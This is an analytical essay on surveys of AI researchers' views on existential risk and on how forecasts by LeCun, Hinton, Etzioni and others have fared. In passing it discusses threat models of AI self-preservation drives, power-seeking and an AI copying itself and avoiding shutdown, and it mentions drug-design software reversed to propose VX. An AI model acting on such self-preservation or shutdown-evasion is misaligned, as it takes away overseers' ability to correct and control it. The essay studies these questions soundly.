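The best-known survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), did ask about danger. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Of 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) took part. Respondents gave the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each saw one of three versions of the question.

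| What causes this outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

Depending on the version, 41% to 51% of respondents chose 10% or more. The means are much higher than the medians because some respondents gave very high numbers. The outcome also includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so 5% is not an estimate of extinction alone.

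The two medians aren't quite consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, but they came from the same random pool. Wording had an even bigger effect elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give them a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how experimenters asked. People gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of some rare events.

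So the survey is poor evidence that the risk is 5%, with the same weaknesses as other extinction probabilities, but it is much better evidence about whether Ng and LeCun represent their colleagues' views. In a separate question about superhuman AI, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. LeCun, who puts the risk below 1%, would be among the other 42%.

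On other questions the sceptics had more support. About 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Respondents also rated how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043, and taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance. But 54% thought Russell's version of the alignment problem, that a machine gives you what you ask for and not what you want, was very important or among the most important problems in the field. Most did not think working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

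### Why Dietterich declined

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher believes. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion, and he wanted a careful analysis of each risk instead. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey didn't specify a mechanism for extinction.

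Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that there should be at least one survey about it. Dietterich's point about assumptions holds for the question on superhuman AI, but the three versions in the table do not require respondents to assume that such a machine will exist, and they produced similar answers.

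Refusals like his could also bias the results. If sceptics tend to decline, the people who remain will be more worried than the field as a whole. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from people attending an event at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band.

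Grace addressed this worry in an October 2025 *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

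This makes it unlikely that the result came from people who were already very worried about AI. It also means that many of the answers were not carefully thought out, since one of the options for "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this." And 85% of the people contacted never replied. If none of them would have said 5% or more, the share who would have said so falls from about half of respondents to about 7.5% of everyone contacted. Nobody has reason to think it is that low, but the survey alone can't rule it out. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which about 10% of those who didn't respond may have stayed out for reasons connected with their opinions.

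### What worries researchers most

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" when Grace wrote. The newest comparable survey with published methods is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 authors of recent papers to take part. They report a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey, but they analysed only 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited.

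O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control, which was counted separately. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). When asked about AI as a whole, 87% thought its benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

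Karanam, a member of the team, wrote *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which answers the question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could still name misinformation on the grounds that it is already happening. If every researcher thought this way, nobody would name extinction, yet the median estimate of its probability would be 5%. The London survey supports Cho's complaint about where attention goes, but provides little evidence about whether the danger is real.

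Both surveys are also old by the standards of this field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 38% preferred faster progress. The survey questions differ, so we can't compare the figures directly, and a researcher might want a slowdown to protect jobs. But the new result makes it harder to present concern about the pace of AI as a fringe view.

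Other recent evidence mostly concerns outcomes short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, who in late 2025 gave 18 out of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But a loss of $100 billion, less than Hurricane Katrina cost, counted as a catastrophe. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns of a real risk that AI's abilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Because only people who agree sign a petition, we can't infer from the signatures what share of their colleagues agree.

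### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind these differences. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 answered. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge.

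Few respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the theory behind the second view. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only its name. (Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) People who knew more about it were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research.

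The link is weak, with a correlation of −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme, who know the vocabulary and work professionally on the risks that worry them. Field also had people read one of four texts, including one by Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed readers' views, which is hard to explain if ignorance was the main obstacle.

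Ignorance certainly can't explain LeCun's position. He debated instrumental convergence at length with Russell, and Ng spent months consulting people who disagreed with him. The survey is more useful for seeing which of the sceptics' premises other researchers share:

- LeCun thinks that current methods won't lead to human-level AI, and only 27% of Field's respondents thought that existing approaches could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey in which 76% of 475 AAAI members considered it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence.
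- LeCun denies that machines will develop a drive to protect themselves, but 51% of Field's respondents expected such drives to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.
- He trusts the off switch, and 35% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.
- Some 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

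With so few respondents, each figure could be off by about 9 points through chance alone.

Where researchers work also seems to affect their views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The field's history may be one reason. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's essay, explains that earlier overpromising had given AI researchers a bad reputation, so the field learned to value rigorous results over predictions.

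### What would move each side?

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for what it calls an adversarial collaboration. For eight weeks the participants read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates. The discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

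The best crux they found was whether, by 2030, an evaluator such as METR would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the others would be reassured if it didn't. But the institute calculated that knowing the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, on average. The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't answer the question, because an agent that can break into a server may be unable to copy itself or prevent people from switching it off.

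Good cruxes are rare because two people who agree on how likely an event is can't expect, on average, that finding out whether it happens will bring them closer together. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic at 0.1%, and both think there is a 10% chance that some AI will pass an alarming test. If one passes, the worried forecaster will move to 38% and the sceptic to 1%. If none does, they will move to 18% and 0%. The gap between them, now 19.9 points, would therefore grow to 37 points after a pass or shrink to 18 points otherwise. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average gap is still 19.9 points.

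The worried forecaster and the sceptic need events whose likelihood they disagree about. Suppose the worried forecaster gave a pass a 50% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk to 30% after a pass and lower it to 10% otherwise. The gap between the two estimates would then be 29 points after a pass and 10 points otherwise. An observer who gives the pass a 30% chance would expect a gap of 15.7 points on average. Even then, the sceptic's estimate would change very little. If someone gives an event a 10% chance, seeing it happen can multiply their estimate of the risk by ten at most, so persuading this sceptic of a 20% risk would take an event they now give a chance of 1 in 200 or less.

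The two groups disagreed about near-term events much less than the institute had expected, and their long-run forecasts showed what they did disagree about. Over the next 1,000 years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a drastic decline in people's lives, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Most of the sceptics therefore thought the danger was probably centuries away, not that the fear was false, which is a version of the complaint that the fear is premature.

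In 2025 the institute scored short-term forecasts from its larger 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025. Both groups of forecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But forecasters who were more worried about extinction were not clearly more accurate across the short-term questions.

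The institute now runs a regular expert panel, LEAP, whose results also need careful reading. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario and corrected it in November 2025 after readers complained.

### LeCun's forecasts

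LeCun has made some unusually definite predictions. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that a machine trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", was "never gonna learn" that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it, because no text contained that information. GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023. Its training data might have included discussions of his example, but the model also handled new variations.

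In talks in 2023 he gave a mathematical reason for expecting language models to fail. They produce text one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time, but a 10,000-token answer would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun said nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

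The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. If it notices and corrects 99% of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.001%, and the 10,000-token answer is correct about 90% of the time. Agents that spend hours writing and testing software do recover from mistakes, and they still produce text token by token. LeCun could call the newer training methods a redesign, but then his prediction ruled out much less than it seemed to.

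He has also been right about important things. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that people have not labelled, was the bulk of the cake, while supervised learning was only the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. Reinforcement learning was getting most of the attention at the time because of AlphaGo, but language models later got most of their knowledge by predicting unlabelled text. He also warned that language models would keep making things up, which they still do.

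Yann LeCun's most useful prediction, made at Davos in January 2025, is that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use current language models as the central component of an AI system. If companies still do so in early 2030, he will have been wrong. Even if he is right, that won't show whether the systems that replace them are safe.

Fewer researchers now make predictions like LeCun's in 2022. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* observes that it has become very hard to find concrete tasks about which researchers would say, "Surely AI will not be able to do that anytime soon." Grace's respondents also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI's model solved one, Navier–Stokes, in 2026.

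### Canaries and cures

In February 2020, again in MIT Technology Review, Etzioni proposed some "canaries" for human-level AI, early warning signs named after the birds miners carried to detect gas. He rejected the full Turing test, in which a machine passes for a person in conversation, because a machine that passed it would already have reached human level. His canaries included programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. None had appeared, so he thought there was plenty of time.

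By late 2026 these signs were at least partly visible. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver in several American cities, though only in areas the company has chosen. In June 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system had solved 85.5% of very difficult medical cases, while experienced doctors working without colleagues or reference books solved 20%. But diagnosing written cases is only part of a doctor's job. Programs that formulate their own learning problems are the most important sign, because formulating such problems is a large part of AI research. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but Kapoor and colleagues found that expert reviewers still rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

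Etzioni deserves credit for naming his warning signs in advance, which LeCun did not do when Griffiths asked him. But Etzioni gave no thresholds, so people can still argue about whether a sign has appeared.

The problem with Ng's early-warning sign for biological weapons, a flood of cheap new cures from drug companies, is worse because the flood could come too late. US regulators approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024, so there was no flood in those years. But new drugs have to pass years of clinical trials, which a terrorist would not run, so AI could become very good at designing molecules long before the number of cures rose.

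One experiment had shown this before Ng spoke. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company reported that they had reversed the goal of their software, which normally avoids toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of these molecules, and designing a poison is much easier than producing and spreading a disease. Still, no cures appeared beforehand as a warning that the software could design poisons.

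AI companies raised the alarm without waiting for Ng's sign. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent. Neither company had shown that its model would make an attack possible, so Ng may still be right that an attack is difficult. A better sign would be a controlled trial in which beginners with AI carry out harmless laboratory steps much more successfully than beginners without it.

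### How the worried researchers' forecasts fared

Hinton made one of the best-known wrong predictions in AI years before he became worried about extinction. In November 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Demand grew instead, and by 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. That year Hinton said that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and hospitals adopt new tools slowly, much as Kapoor and colleagues would expect.

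Yudkowsky did better with a forecast about mathematics. In an exchange with Christiano that began in late 2021, he put the chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16% or more. Christiano, who then expected more gradual progress, said 8%. AI reached that level in time, so Yudkowsky had given the outcome at least twice the probability Christiano had. This result alone would justify moving from equal confidence in the two men's outlooks on AI progress to about two to one in favour of Yudkowsky's. It doesn't support his claim that advanced AI would kill everyone, which Christiano considers far less likely.

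People can also forecast AI reasonably well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey that helps track whether AI is starting to automate its own development, as some worried researchers expect. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.
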